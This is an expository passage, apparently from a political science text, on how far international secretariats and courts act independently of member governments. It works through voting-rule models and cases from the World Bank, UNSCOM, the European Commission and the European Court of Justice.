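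Suppose the leading state has 16% of the votes, roughly the American share at the World Bank, and a project needs half of all votes. If the leading state supports the project, the secretariat needs 34 of the other members' 84 percentage points, or about 40% of their votes. If the leading state opposes it, the secretariat needs 50 of the 84, or about 60%. The secretariat will therefore propose a mediocre project that the leading state likes and hold back a somewhat better one that the leading state dislikes, even if nobody makes any threats.

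The secretariat adjusts its proposals less as it becomes more expert. Members who trust its assessment will approve good projects whatever the leading state thinks, so the secretariat has less reason to please that state. If the secretariat's knowledge were perfect and members had no private interests in the projects, it would stop adjusting its proposals altogether, and the leading state might prefer to leave. The model therefore only partly supports the view that governments stay in charge, because an expert secretariat can escape the influence of its most powerful member but still needs a majority for every project. The model also assumes that the secretariat always reports its assessment honestly, which rules out one way officials might mislead governments.

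The United States does lose votes on development bank loans. Malis and colleagues cite a State Department report on more than 500 loans between January 1977 and April 1978. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and the banks approved all 27. Between 1992 and 1996 it cast more than 100 votes against loans on environmental grounds, and the banks' boards approved nearly all of those loans. These defeats show that Washington has no general veto over lending, but they don't show how many projects the staff dropped because they expected American opposition, so counting lost votes has the same weakness as counting punishments.

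### What would refute the view

If Moravcsik is right, the records of a successful proposal by officials should usually show that a government was promoting something similar at the same time or earlier. Proposals without a government behind them should fail. Officials should make a difference mainly on new issues that cut across ministries, and their influence should fade once governments pay attention. When they do have influence, they should help governments find a better deal for everyone without changing who gains most.

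Stone's theory predicts that staff will follow the rules in routine cases and bend them when the leading state cares strongly about the result. If officials obey because they fear punishment, they should become bolder when governments are divided or distracted, even if governments have never punished them.

The view cannot be refuted if its supporters treat every outcome as evidence that governments consented. They could cite a secretariat's obedience as proof that governments are in control and still say, when it disobeys, that governments did not mind. To avoid this, researchers have to check whether governments that opposed a change beforehand could have reversed it.

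Powerful states at first refused to create the UN Development Programme, so its eventual creation counts against the claim that powerful governments always decide. It is consistent with the weaker claim that member governments decide collectively, because poor countries wanted the agency and had a majority in the General Assembly. Refuting that claim would require a case in which officials gained a power that most member governments opposed, and kept it even though those governments knew about it and had the votes to take it away.

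## The view that it depends on the terms of delegation

Haas expected officials to push integration forward, while Moravcsik expects governments to keep control of it. Pollack (1995), in *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy?*, objected that neither school had offered testable claims about when officials have influence. Pollack borrowed an answer from research on the US Congress and developed it in *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda-Setting in the European Community* (1997) and a 2003 book. In this account, an agent's autonomy varies with four conditions.

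- Preferences matter in two ways. An agent has a reason to resist only if it wants something different from what governments want, and resistance is easier if governments also disagree with one another.
- Information determines whether governments notice what the agent is doing.
- Voting rules fix how many governments must agree before they can overrule or punish the agent.
- Sanctions also cost the governments that impose them something, such as months of negotiation or the loss of a useful service.

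Pollack argues that because governments must agree on sanctions before imposing them, an agent can depart far from what most governments want, as long as it never antagonizes enough of them at once to bring sanctions.

### How the voting rule sets the agent's range

A small model shows how far an agent can drift. Suppose a secretariat chooses a policy from 0 to 10, such as how many inspections to carry out each year. Government A wants 1, B wants 3, C wants 5, D wants 7 and E wants 9, and each prefers numbers closer to its own. The secretariat chooses first, and its choice stands unless enough governments prefer the same change.

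Under simple majority, three of the five governments must agree to overrule the secretariat. If it chooses 6, A, B and C prefer 5 and overrule it. If it chooses 4, C, D and E do the same. It can't be overruled if it chooses 5, because only two governments want a lower number and only two want a higher one.

Under a four-fifths rule, four of the five must agree to overrule a policy. If the policy is at 7, A, B and C want a lower number, but D is content and E wants a higher one, so it can't be overruled. If it is at 7.5, D joins the other three and they overrule it. The same reasoning applies at the low end, so the safe range runs from 3 to 7.

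Under unanimity, everything from 1 to 9 is safe. Even at 8, where four of the five governments want fewer inspections, E can block any reduction.

Now suppose that each government dislikes the trouble of an override as much as it would dislike a policy one step further from its ideal. C will then put up with 6, because the gain from moving to 5 would only offset the trouble of the override. Each range widens by one step at both ends.

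| Governments that must agree | Safe policies if an override is free | Safe policies if it costs each government one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5 only | 4 to 6 |
| Four of five | 3 to 7 | 2 to 8 |
| All five | 1 to 9 | 0 to 10 |

The harder it is for governments to agree to reverse a secretariat's decision, the more freedom the secretariat has. If an override carries a penalty of one unit, a secretariat that wants 10 must settle for 6 under the rule that makes overrides easiest. Under the rule that makes them hardest, it gets the full 10, although only one government wants more than 7.

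The voting rule does this only if governments disagree. If the five wanted 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, unanimity without costs would protect only the range from 4 to 6. The secretariat's own wishes matter too, since a secretariat that wants 5 will choose 5 under any rule. The model also assumes that governments can see what the secretariat has done. If they cannot, the secretariat may get away with choices outside the safe range.

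The European treaties make some controls on the Commission easier to use than others. Governments can overturn some Commission decisions by a weighted majority, but they need unanimity to change its treaty powers. Pollack calls treaty revision the "nuclear option" and expects governments to use it rarely, when the Commission has flagrantly defied all of them.

Voting rules also differ between organisations. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, points out that NATO's council must be unanimous to give a military commander new orders, while a simple majority of states is enough in the WHO's assembly. The World Bank's board decides by a majority of shares, and as few as eight countries can hold that majority. But changing the Bank's founding articles takes 85% of the votes, so the United States, the only member with more than 15%, can block a change alone.

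Hawkins and colleagues also expect governments to delegate less often when their preferences differ widely. The agents with the most freedom may therefore be those that governments created while they agreed with each other and could no longer redirect once they disagreed.

### When a strict rule holds the agent back

A strict voting rule has the opposite effect if the agent needs approval before acting. Suppose the present policy is 2, the secretariat wants 9, and it may propose a new policy that governments can only accept or reject.

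- If three votes are enough, the secretariat must win over C, which wants 5. C prefers anything below 8 to the present 2, so a proposal of 7.9 passes.
- If four votes are necessary, it must also win over B, which wants 3 and will accept nothing above 4. The secretariat can get 3.9.
- If all five must agree, it also needs A, which wants 1 and prefers 2 to anything higher. No increase passes.

The rule for amendments is just as important. If three governments could amend the proposal of 7.9, A, B and C would bring it down to 5. If amending it required a unanimous vote, D and E would block the change and the proposal would pass at 7.9. Pollack concludes that a body with the right to propose has most influence where governments can adopt its proposals more easily than they can amend them.

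Strict decision rules can also hurt an agent that needs regular approval from governments. The United States could not rewrite the WTO Appellate Body's past rulings on its own, but it could block the appointment of new judges. Whether deadlock gives an agent more freedom or stops it from functioning depends on what happens when governments do nothing.

### Collective and multiple principals

In the voting model, the five governments are a collective principal, meaning a group that decides together and has one contract with the agent. No member can change that contract alone. Tierney thinks this is the usual arrangement in international organisations, and that scholars often mistakenly treat each member as a separate principal. They then see slack whenever one government is unhappy.

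The political scientist David Lake has illustrated the mistake with his own congressman. Lake was a liberal Democrat in a heavily Republican district and usually disliked how the congressman voted, but a congressman who follows the majority of his constituents is not shirking. Similarly, French anger about UNHCR's work in Tunisia did not prove that the office had disobeyed its principal.

Tierney's main case is UNSCOM, the inspectorate that the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War. UNSCOM was to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The Council could give UNSCOM new orders only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

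In 1991 the Council agreed on what it wanted and gave the inspectors wide powers. UNSCOM then set up its own unit to analyse intelligence, although the American representative objected. In 1995 it added a unit to uncover what Iraq was hiding, despite Russian opposition. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspectors were too aggressive, UNSCOM refused to change its methods without an instruction from the whole Council, and the permanent members could not agree on one.

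Tierney treats this as evidence that formal rules constrain even great powers on matters of war. Two years earlier, Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had judged that pressure from the United States and others left the inspectors little autonomy. The two judgements may refer to different things, since a body can be free of binding orders and still be under heavy pressure. UNSCOM's defiance of Russia and France is also weak evidence about American influence, because the inspectors got most of their outside intelligence from the United States and Britain. Deadlock did not protect UNSCOM permanently. The inspectors stopped work in January 1999, and the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate that December.

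An agent has multiple principals when separate parties each have their own contract with it. The US president and Congress can each reward or punish a federal agency without asking the other. The European Commission likewise answers to both the Council and the European Parliament, and the Parliament has used its own authority to force out all the commissioners.

An agent can sometimes play such principals off against each other. Suppose a secretariat gets half its money from an assembly of governments and half from a private foundation, under separate agreements. If the assembly stops paying for a programme that the foundation likes, the secretariat can ask the foundation to pay instead. It can also tell each funder that the other insists on something the staff want to do anyway, which will work if the funders do not check with each other.

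How much disagreement between principals helps an agent depends on whether each principal can act alone. Suppose one wants a policy of 3 and the other wants 7. If both must agree to overrule the agent, it can safely choose anything from 3 to 7, so an agent with a collective principal gains when the members are deadlocked. If either can overrule it alone, no policy is safe, so an agent with multiple principals needs the active support of at least one to undo what another has done.

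### Environmental reform at the World Bank

In the early 1980s the World Bank helped pay for Polonoroeste, a road and settlement scheme that sped up deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. Environmental groups took their complaints to the US Congress, which votes on American contributions to the Bank. The Bank set up an environment department in 1987 and began to require environmental assessments of projects in 1989. In 1992 an independent review condemned the Bank's handling of the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. The following year the Bank's board created an Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people who say a project has harmed them.

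Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, studied the World Bank's reforms and lending between 1980 and 2000. They argued that principal-agent theory could explain both why an organisation departs from its members' wishes and how those members correct it. In their view, some existing theories could not explain the departure, and others left out the part member states played in reform.

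They named four ways for governments to bring an organisation back into line: staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts. Hiring specialists for an environment department would be staff selection, and compulsory environmental assessments are a procedural check. The Inspection Panel is a form of "fire alarm" monitoring, which relies on people near a project to watch for problems.

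Nielson and Tierney also wanted to explain the effect of long chains of delegation. Voters choose governments, governments instruct the Bank's board, the board instructs its president, and the president instructs the staff. If each of the four links passed on nine-tenths of what it received, only about two-thirds of the voters' wishes would reach the staff (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). A large gap between what voters want and what the Bank does can therefore arise without anyone in the chain defying instructions.

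Tamar Gutner (2005), who had written a book on development banks and the environment, replied in *World Bank Environmental Reform*. She agreed that the article made a strong case for using principal-agent theory on international organisations. But according to Nielson and Tierney (2005), in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, she doubted that their model was new and objected to their methods and data.

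Another explanation for the Bank's failures, besides wayward staff, is that governments gave it tasks that were hard to combine. They wanted it to lend large sums for development and also to protect forests and rivers, and incentives on both sides rewarded the lending. If governments themselves kept asking for more loans, stricter control of the staff would not have closed the gap between the Bank's environmental promises and its performance.

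The case is good evidence that governments can reform an organisation without closing it or dismissing most of its staff. It is weaker evidence of why the reforms worked, to the extent that they did, because governments' wishes, the Bank's procedures and public attitudes all changed within a few years of one another. Bank staff may have changed their minds too. Lending patterns also show only what the Bank agreed to finance, which may differ from what its projects did to the environment.

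### Delegates chosen for their independence

Principal-agent theory assumes that governments want agents to do as they are told. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, argues that this assumption is wrong for some delegates, especially international courts. There were 7 such courts in 1985 and 26 when Alter wrote.

Alter builds on Majone's point that a delegate who takes orders cannot make a government's promises more believable. In a 2001 article, Majone argued that governments should choose a loyal agent and supervise it if they want to save effort, but if they want credibility, they should choose someone whose values visibly differ from their own and then not interfere. Governments that punish such a delegate for an unwelcome decision destroy the credibility they were trying to gain.

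Alter calls this independent delegate a trustee and gives it three defining features. Governments choose a trustee for its personal or professional reputation. They authorise it to decide by its own best judgement or the standards of its profession. The trustee makes those decisions on behalf of a beneficiary other than the governments, such as the public.

These features change what counts as disobedience. An ordinary agent disobeys when it departs from the principal's wishes, but a trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it had the authority to make the decision and used that authority for its proper purpose.

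They also make threats less effective. An unhappy government must persuade the others that the trustee acted improperly, or that the situation before its decision was better. The trustee may prefer losing its post to losing its professional reputation. If the public thinks a ruling was fair, governments that attack it may look worse than the judges. Alter therefore expects governments to argue with a trustee, question its legitimacy, settle cases before it can rule, or give new tasks to someone else.

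The legal scholar Paul Stephan takes the opposite view of judges. He argues that judges have an incentive not to upset the countries that nominate them, because governments can replace them.

Among the principal-agent theorists who have replied to Alter, Tierney says the word "trustee" adds nothing. He argues that anyone who receives a conditional grant of authority is an agent, even one who does nothing the principal wants, and that the theory is meant to explain why some agents obey more than others. The voting model can also accommodate a trustee. Suppose that overruling a respected court leaves each government four units worse off, because foreign investors and voters stop trusting its promises. C will then tolerate anything from 1 to 9, so the court is as free under simple majority as an ordinary secretariat is under unanimity when governments can overrule it without penalty.

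The other reply draws on evidence about how governments appoint members of the WTO's Appellate Body. In *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, Elsig and Pollack (2012) concluded that these appointments were highly political, with governments supporting candidates whose views they liked and opposing those they expected to be too activist. That is hard to reconcile with governments simply looking for the best independent judge.

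This does not refute Alter, who accepts that governments can influence a trustee when they appoint it. The disagreement is about their influence afterwards. The difficulty of overruling a decision explains why governments leave it in place, but Alter also claims that threats would not change what the trustee decides. If judges care more about their reputation than their jobs, stronger threats will not make them more obedient, although governments may still be able to reverse their rulings.

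Alter treats agents and trustees as two ends of a scale, which makes the argument relevant to secretariats. A body that begins with only the authority governments gave it can gain more by becoming known for its expertise or fairness. It then moves towards the trustee end without any change in its mandate, and governments find the same formal sanctions harder to use.

### How far the theory can be tested

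Principal-agent theory may be flexible enough to support opposite conclusions. Alter points out that the theory lists conditions that give an agent more or less freedom but does not rank them. Scholars have used it to argue both that governments control the European Court of Justice, because judges need reappointment after fairly short terms, and that the Court has considerable autonomy, because governments must agree unanimously to change European rules. Alter cites work by the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett for both arguments.

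A further difficulty is that researchers often infer what governments want from what they do. In the voting model, if an override costs one unit, governments deciding by simple majority will not override a secretariat that chooses 6. A researcher who saw no protest might conclude that governments wanted 6, when three of the five wanted 5 or less.

Hawkins and colleagues treat principal-agent theory as a way of organising an explanation and do not claim that it predicts anything by itself. Researchers must take the preferences from another theory, which may assume that officials are selfish, altruistic or poorly informed. In *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation*, Pollack (2007) dismissed some of the criticism as "red herrings" that misunderstood the approach, but treated other objections as real disputes about evidence.

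Tierney's solution is to begin with the formal rules. Voting thresholds and mandates exist in writing before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers cannot adjust them to fit it. But this leaves out informal influence of the kind Stone found at the IMF. Tierney accepts that such influence may matter but thinks adding it would make the theory seem to explain more than it does. He also concedes that predictions from formal rules will fail if staff answer mainly to lobby groups, commercial banks or people who bribe them.

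Formal controls do not always predict behaviour. Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill found in *More Control* that NATO's staff did not slack despite loose control, while the risk of slack at the IMF was high despite tight control.

A fair test would record the voting rule and each government's preferences before the agent acts, then observe what happens when one of them changes. Suppose that a secretariat has set policy at 8 under unanimity, and governments switch to simple majority without changing their preferences. If an override is worthwhile only when it gains governments more than one unit, the secretariat should move the policy to 6 or governments should overrule it. If the policy stays at 8, something other than the voting rule is protecting the secretariat, such as a reputation that makes it hard to overrule.

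## Did the European Commission change what governments agreed?

Jacques Delors became president of the European Commission in January 1985. Thirteen months later, member governments signed the Single European Act, the first major revision of the Treaty of Rome. Many people credit Delors with the Act, but the timing alone does not show that he caused it. That also depends on what governments would have agreed without the Commission. If they would have signed much the same treaty at much the same time, the Commission made no difference to the result.

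Nobody can rerun a negotiation, so researchers compare what governments and officials each wanted beforehand with what governments finally agreed.

### The power to propose

The Commission has no vote when governments change the treaties. It is much stronger in ordinary law-making, because on most subjects only the Commission may propose a law. *Is the power of the European Commission underestimated?* (Blom-Hansen, 2019) describes several ways the Commission can exploit this position.

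- The Commission can refuse to propose. The Council and the European Parliament may ask for a law, but the Commission can decline if it gives its reasons.
- It can withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted on it. In its work programme for 2015 the Commission announced that it would drop 80 proposals, and it complained that negotiators sometimes watered proposals down until they were useless.
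- It can choose the treaty article on which a law rests, and the article determines the voting rule. In the early 1990s it presented limits on working hours as a health and safety measure. That article required only a weighted majority, so Britain could not veto the law.

The Commission's right to propose laws gives it less control over their content than it used to. Under the procedure that now applies to most laws, the Council and the Parliament can negotiate changes directly with each other. Most scholars think that, as a result, governments no longer find the Commission's proposals easier to adopt than to amend. But the Commission can still stop a law from being considered.

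The Commission's success rate is a poor guide to its influence, because the Commission can find out in advance what governments will accept. It has about 700 expert groups, most of them made up of officials from national ministries, whom it can consult before making a proposal.

### Delors and the single market

Treaty negotiations are a better test of persuasion, because the Commission cannot rely on its formal powers there. The Single European Act committed governments to completing a single market by the end of 1992, removing obstacles such as border checks and conflicting product standards. It also let them pass most of the necessary laws by weighted majority instead of unanimity.

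The best-known case for the Commission's influence is Sandholtz and Zysman's *1992* (1989). They argued that Japan's rise and the relative decline of the United States made European leaders rethink their position. National economic strategies had failed, and left-wing parties had changed their views. The Commission then provided leadership, backed by a coalition of large companies. They thought this took political insight more than technical knowledge, because leaders were facing a new situation. They also suggested that the most important spillover from earlier integration was the Commission itself, a permanent advocate of more integration that didn't exist when governments founded the first European institutions.

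Some of the history fits, as Ballor's *Market Making as Crisis Management* shows how closely commissioners worked with business. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, wanted large companies to have a forum like the US Business Roundtable, and the European Roundtable of Industrialists began in April 1983. In 1984 Wisse Dekker, head of the electronics firm Philips, published a plan to remove physical, technical and fiscal barriers to trade by 1990. In June 1985 Arthur Cockfield, the commissioner for the internal market, presented a White Paper with 279 measures to remove the same three kinds of barrier.

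But governments had asked for something like this. The West German and Italian foreign ministers wrote in 1981 that the common market must be "brought to completion". In 1983 heads of government made this one of their aims and asked the Commission for proposals. In the autumn of 1984 Delors toured the national capitals with four possible projects: common defence, monetary union, institutional reform and the internal market. Only the internal market had every government's support. Delors would have preferred a single currency, but governments decided which project went ahead.

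The evidence about business is mixed too. Cockfield recalled in his memoirs that the project had no greater supporters than the leaders of European industry. But according to Moravcsik, the Roundtable at first discouraged the Commission from pursuing the White Paper and became an influential supporter only after governments had agreed to it. If so, the Roundtable cannot have pushed governments into agreeing. Cockfield's recollection is the weaker evidence because he regarded himself as the father of the single market. Still, Dekker's plan shows that some businessmen were enthusiastic early on.

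### Five negotiations compared

Moravcsik thought that scholars, including himself in some earlier work, had generalised too readily from the Single European Act. He compared the Act with four other major bargains, and in each case checked whether governments themselves had done the initiating, mediating and mobilising.

He also looked for signs that governments had missed a deal that would have benefited them all, because they needed a mediator only if they had missed one. Such signs would include complaints from participants, criticism from later commentators, or an important government whose interests nobody had considered.

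| Negotiation | What leading officials wanted | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome, 1955–57 | Jean Monnet promoted an atomic energy body and opposed the common market until late | Both, with the common market based mainly on German and Dutch proposals |
| Common Agricultural Policy, 1960s | Low support prices and openness to imports | High prices and protection, as a compromise between France and Germany |
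| European Monetary System, 1978–79 | Roy Jenkins wanted large transfers to poorer countries | A Franco-German plan to stabilise exchange rates, without those transfers |
| Single European Act, 1985–86 | Delors also wanted monetary union and common defence | A single market, using a package that the Commission had assembled |
| Maastricht Treaty, 1991 | Delors opposed German terms for monetary union, including strict entry criteria | Monetary union, largely on German terms |

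Moravcsik found that officials were either redundant or unsuccessful in four of the five negotiations. Jenkins claimed less than a quarter of the credit for the 1978 monetary proposals, and Moravcsik thought even that was too much. During the Maastricht talks, Delors helped organise a radical Dutch draft treaty, but governments voted almost unanimously not to discuss it.

The Single European Act was different because the Commission and the European Parliament produced a detailed plan before governments had debated one of their own. Britain had made proposals, but they had gained little support. The subject was spread across ministries, and it had such low priority that one insider could not recall a national minister attending any Council meeting about it. Moravcsik concluded that without the officials, such a broad plan would probably not have developed as quickly or as thoroughly.

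But he found no sign that officials had changed who gained most. The White Paper dealt with plant health rules that mattered to French business, cross-border services that mattered to Britain, and customs formalities that mattered to Germany and its smaller neighbours.

Moravcsik gives more credit to the Commission as an institution than to Delors. The Commission had proposed its first programme for removing technical barriers in 1969. Karl-Heinz Narjes, who held the internal market post before Cockfield, had already won agreement on a common customs form. One official said that Cockfield found most of the White Paper's proposals in "the desk drawers of Commission officials". This counts against explanations based on exceptional leaders, but it supports Sandholtz and Zysman's point about a permanent advocate, because a temporary negotiating team would not have had a stock of earlier proposals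 to draw on.

The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that treaties depend on the Commission. It is less conclusive about whether governments find every good bargain without help, because nobody would complain about missing a deal that nobody had thought of. The farm negotiations also tested more than persuasion, since the Commission had the sole right to propose farm laws. It is more striking, then, that the Commission still lost the argument on farm prices.

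Moravcsik may also understate how much the exception mattered. Once a weighted majority could pass single market laws, the Commission no longer had to satisfy the most reluctant government. By helping to bring about the Act sooner, Commission officials strengthened their own position in later law-making. This gain was not slack, because governments had agreed to it in order to get the market laws passed.

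The change in governments' wishes may explain more than the change of president. Delors said that his predecessor, Gaston Thorn, had submitted about fifteen plans to deepen the single market, and that all had failed because of the unanimity rule. According to the political scientist Simon Hix, whom Blom-Hansen cites, the governments whose votes decided the outcome under Delors wanted policies far from the existing ones, so they would accept a wide range of proposals. By the late 1990s, existing policies were much closer to what they wanted, and the Commission had little room to propose anything new. This supports the view that an agent's influence depends on governments' preferences and the voting rule.

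### Hallstein's defeat in 1965

Walter Hallstein, the Commission's first president, tried to expand its role in much less favourable conditions. On 31 March 1965 the Commission presented three proposals, which Bajon describes as a linked set in *The European Commissioners and the Empty Chair Crisis of 1965-66*. One would finance the farm policy until 1970. Another would give the Community its own revenue, so that it depended less on national contributions. The third would give the European Parliament more power over the budget. CVCE's *The empty chair crisis* notes that the plan also gave the Commission a larger role.

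Hallstein hoped that France's president, Charles de Gaulle, would accept the other two proposals to get the money for farming. According to Moravcsik, Hallstein ignored warnings from French and German commissioners. De Gaulle also objected to the majority voting due to begin in January 1966. When the talks failed at the end of June 1965, France stopped attending Council meetings for about six months.

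The crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, which in practice let a government block a majority vote by claiming that a vital interest was at stake. *Spanning the river*, a study of the crisis, concludes that all six governments could claim victory and that the only evident loser was the Commission, the "seventh party at the table". Hallstein lost his post in 1967.

This is the clearest case for the view that governments stay in charge. Hallstein was experienced and ambitious, and several governments supported him, but he could not overcome determined opposition from one. The case also fits the view that the terms on which governments delegate power matter, because the plan needed unanimous agreement.

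In 1970, the year after de Gaulle resigned, governments gave the Community its own revenue and the Parliament some budget powers. These were Hallstein's ideas, and governments adopted them despite his earlier defeat, but only after the French government changed.

### Gains in everyday law-making

Some of the Commission's clearest gains came without any change to the treaties. In the 1980s most European governments gave a state telephone company the exclusive right to sell or connect telephones and other equipment. Article 90(3) of the Treaty of Rome let the Commission issue directives on public monopolies without a vote in the Council. The Commission used this power in 1988 to issue *Competition in the markets in telecommunications terminal equipment*. The directive required governments to end exclusive rights to import, sell, connect and maintain such equipment, as EU Monitor's *Directive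 1988/301* explains.

France took the Commission to the European Court of Justice, with support from other governments, and in 1991 the Court upheld most of the directive. But an Advocate General, who advises the Court's judges, wrote in an opinion available on lagen.nu that governments had challenged only the Commission's use of Article 90(3). They had already broadly accepted the aim of opening the market. According to another court document on lagen.nu, the Council made a common telecommunications market a major policy goal in June 1988, six weeks after the directive.

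Governments therefore agreed with the policy but objected to losing their vote on it. The Commission still moved carefully when it used the same article again for its 1990 directive, *Competition in the markets for telecommunications services*. The directive did not cover mobile telephones, paging or satellite services, according to CORDIS's *Competition in the markets for telecommunication services*.

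The Commission could act alone on telecommunications, but it needed a new law to control company mergers. In 1973 it first asked for the power to approve or block large mergers, and governments refused for sixteen years. Britain and Germany had their own merger authorities and did not want to give up important cases.

In 1987, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the tobacco company Philip Morris that the treaty's existing ban on anti-competitive agreements could apply when a company bought shares in a rival. The Commission could now threaten to challenge such deals one by one, and companies could not be sure which deals were safe.

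Suppose a government scores its options out of ten. It gives 10 to having no European merger control, 6 to a clear European rule that covers only the largest mergers, and 3 to unpredictable intervention by the Commission. Before the ruling, the government could refuse the rule and keep its 10. After the ruling, refusing would leave it with 3, so it would accept the rule even though its preferences had not changed.

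Governments unanimously adopted the Merger Regulation in December 1989. It covered mergers between companies with combined worldwide sales of more than 5 billion ecus (the European currency unit of the time), a much higher threshold than the Commission had sought. Although the governments formally consented, some would have preferred no regulation at all if they could have returned to the situation before the ruling. The case is therefore better evidence that the terms of delegation matter than it is for either of the other views. The Commission had wanted the power since 1973, but got it only when governments had more to lose by refusing.

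Officials sometimes relied on allies instead of legal powers. Blom-Hansen describes how the Commission's environment department built a coalition in the late 1980s to make biotechnology rules stricter. The coalition of campaign groups, scientists, journalists and national environment ministers overturned a policy that had favoured business. This is a success for entrepreneurial officials, but the governments they faced were divided. The officials worked with one group of ministries against the interests that other ministries protected, much as Moravcsik's explanation of the single market would predict.

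### Has the Commission lost power?

Many scholars believe that the Commission has declined since the Maastricht Treaty. One group, the new intergovernmentalists, argues that governments now prefer to launch policies through the European Council, where their leaders meet. Governments have also given new tasks to bodies other than the Commission, such as the European Central Bank and specialised agencies.

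Hodson, in *The Little Engine that Wouldn't*, examined the Commission's economic proposals from 2007 to 2011 and found few attempts to shift authority from governments to the EU, even though the financial crisis gave the Commission an opportunity to seek more power. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France called for stronger financial supervision in August 2007, six days after the first market trouble, but José Manuel Barroso, the Commission's president, made no substantial public comment on regulation until January 2008. The Commission was also slow to support joint government borrowing. Its clearest bid for more authority was its September 2011 proposal for a tax on financial transactions, which would have given the EU some revenue of its own.

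Hodson's first explanation is that officials may have avoided proposals that governments were likely to reject, which would suggest that governments controlled them without having to say no. But this does not explain why Barroso defended existing budget rules when international support for extra spending was growing. Hodson's second explanation is that Barroso, who led a centre-right Commission, cared more about balanced budgets and light regulation than about further integration. Pollack and Moravcsik had assumed that the Commission would generally favour more integration. If Hodson is right, a secretariat may pass up a chance to expand its powers because its leaders have other priorities.

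In *The Commission*, Becker, Bauer and colleagues reject the idea that the European Council pushed the Commission aside. They attribute the Commission's restraint to Barroso, who gave the president's office much tighter control over new proposals. The staff still wanted to expand policy. In a 2008 survey, 79% of them disagreed that the Commission should focus on managing existing policies instead of developing new ones.

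Barroso cannot have caused most of the fall in legislation, however, because it happened before he took office at the end of 2004. According to Becker and colleagues' figures, the Commission proposed an average of 456 regulations a year in 1985–89, 227 in 2000–04 and 190 in 2005–09. The number fell partly because much of the single market was complete. Proposals on customs, for example, fell from 112 in 1989 to 19 in 2009. Over the same twenty years the Commission published far more reports and policy papers. These counts don't measure influence directly, since one important law can matter more than a hundred technical ones.

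Blom-Hansen argues that people who see only decline overlook the tools the Commission still has. The new agencies also tend to work closely with it. He gives examples of the Commission using these tools but does not measure how often they change the result. He notes that the Commission has sometimes given power back, as when it moved to return some competition cases to national authorities in 2002.

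Since 2020 the Commission has taken on large new tasks, though governments had often moved first. In March 2020 nine governments, including France, Italy and Spain, called for joint borrowing to deal with the pandemic. France and Germany proposed a €500 billion recovery fund in May, and the Commission presented its own €750 billion plan nine days later. Governments approved the total but cut the share of grants. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had also begun negotiating jointly for vaccines before the Commission took over purchasing for every member state. By Moravcsik's test, the Commission was largely redundant in starting both policies, although it did much of the designing and running of them.

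The Commission's officials took more of a lead on defence. On 4 March 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed lending governments up to €150 billion to buy arms, and national leaders welcomed the idea two days later. The Commission based the scheme on an emergency treaty article that requires a weighted majority in the Council but doesn't require a vote in the European Parliament. The Council adopted the scheme in May, and the Parliament challenged the choice of article in court.

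## Why did governments not reverse the European Court of Justice?

Some governments usually backed the European Commission's biggest gains in power. The European Court of Justice is harder to reconcile with the view that governments stay in charge. Between 1963 and 1971, its judges gave three rulings that greatly extended the reach of European law. Before each ruling, governments had argued that the treaty did not allow it. Governments never amended the treaty to cancel the rulings, and scholars disagree about whether they were unwilling or unable to do so.

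### The rulings of 1963, 1964 and 1971

In September 1960 the Dutch company Van Gend & Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged a duty of 8%. The company said the duty had been 3% when the Treaty of Rome took effect. Article 12 of the treaty barred member states from raising customs duties on one another's goods. A Dutch tax tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether a private company could rely on that article in a national court.

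Article 12 mentioned only member states. The Netherlands, Belgium and West Germany, half of the six members, told the Court that the article created obligations between governments and gave companies no rights. The treaty already allowed the Commission or another member state to take a government to the Court for breaking its promises. West Germany added that a German customs law contrary to Article 12 would still be valid in Germany. The Court's own Advocate General advised that the article imposed a duty only on states.

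The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) reached the opposite conclusion. The judges relied on the treaty's "spirit" and "general scheme" as well as its wording. They noted that its preamble referred to peoples as well as governments, and that Article 12 was a clear prohibition that needed no further legislation. They concluded that the treaty had created "a new legal order" in which individuals had rights that national courts must protect, a principle lawyers call direct effect. The judges left the Dutch tribunal to decide whether the customs duty had actually increased. Even the Commission thought it had not, though it supported the company on the principle.

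The next ruling dealt with national laws that contradict the treaty. Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the companies affected, disputed his electricity bill in a small claims court in Milan, arguing that the nationalisation broke the treaty. The first judge consulted only Italy's Constitutional Court, which answered that a later Italian law must prevail over earlier European law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Costa sued again over a second bill, and a different judge also consulted the European Court of Justice.

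The Italian government called the request "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. The treaty did not state which law came first. The closest clause was Article 189, which made European regulations "directly applicable in all Member States". In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the European Court of Justice inferred, partly from this article, that European law must prevail. If a government could escape its obligations by passing a new law, the court reasoned, European law would differ from country to country, and the treaty's procedures for requesting exemptions would be pointless. The argument from Article 189 is open to question, since the article concerned regulations and Costa was relying on the treaty itself.

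Costa gained little from the ruling. Two of the four articles he cited gave him no rights he could enforce in court. Italy complied with the third as long as it treated foreigners no worse than its own citizens, and the judges left the Milan court to apply the fourth, on state monopolies.

The 1971 case was about who could conclude agreements with countries outside the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Five of the six members had signed an agreement on lorry drivers' working hours in 1962 (ERTA in English, AETR in French), but too few countries ratified it. While governments were renegotiating it, the Council adopted a European regulation on the same subject. In March 1970 ministers decided that the six governments would conclude the agreement themselves. The Commission sued the Council, arguing that only the Community could conclude it.

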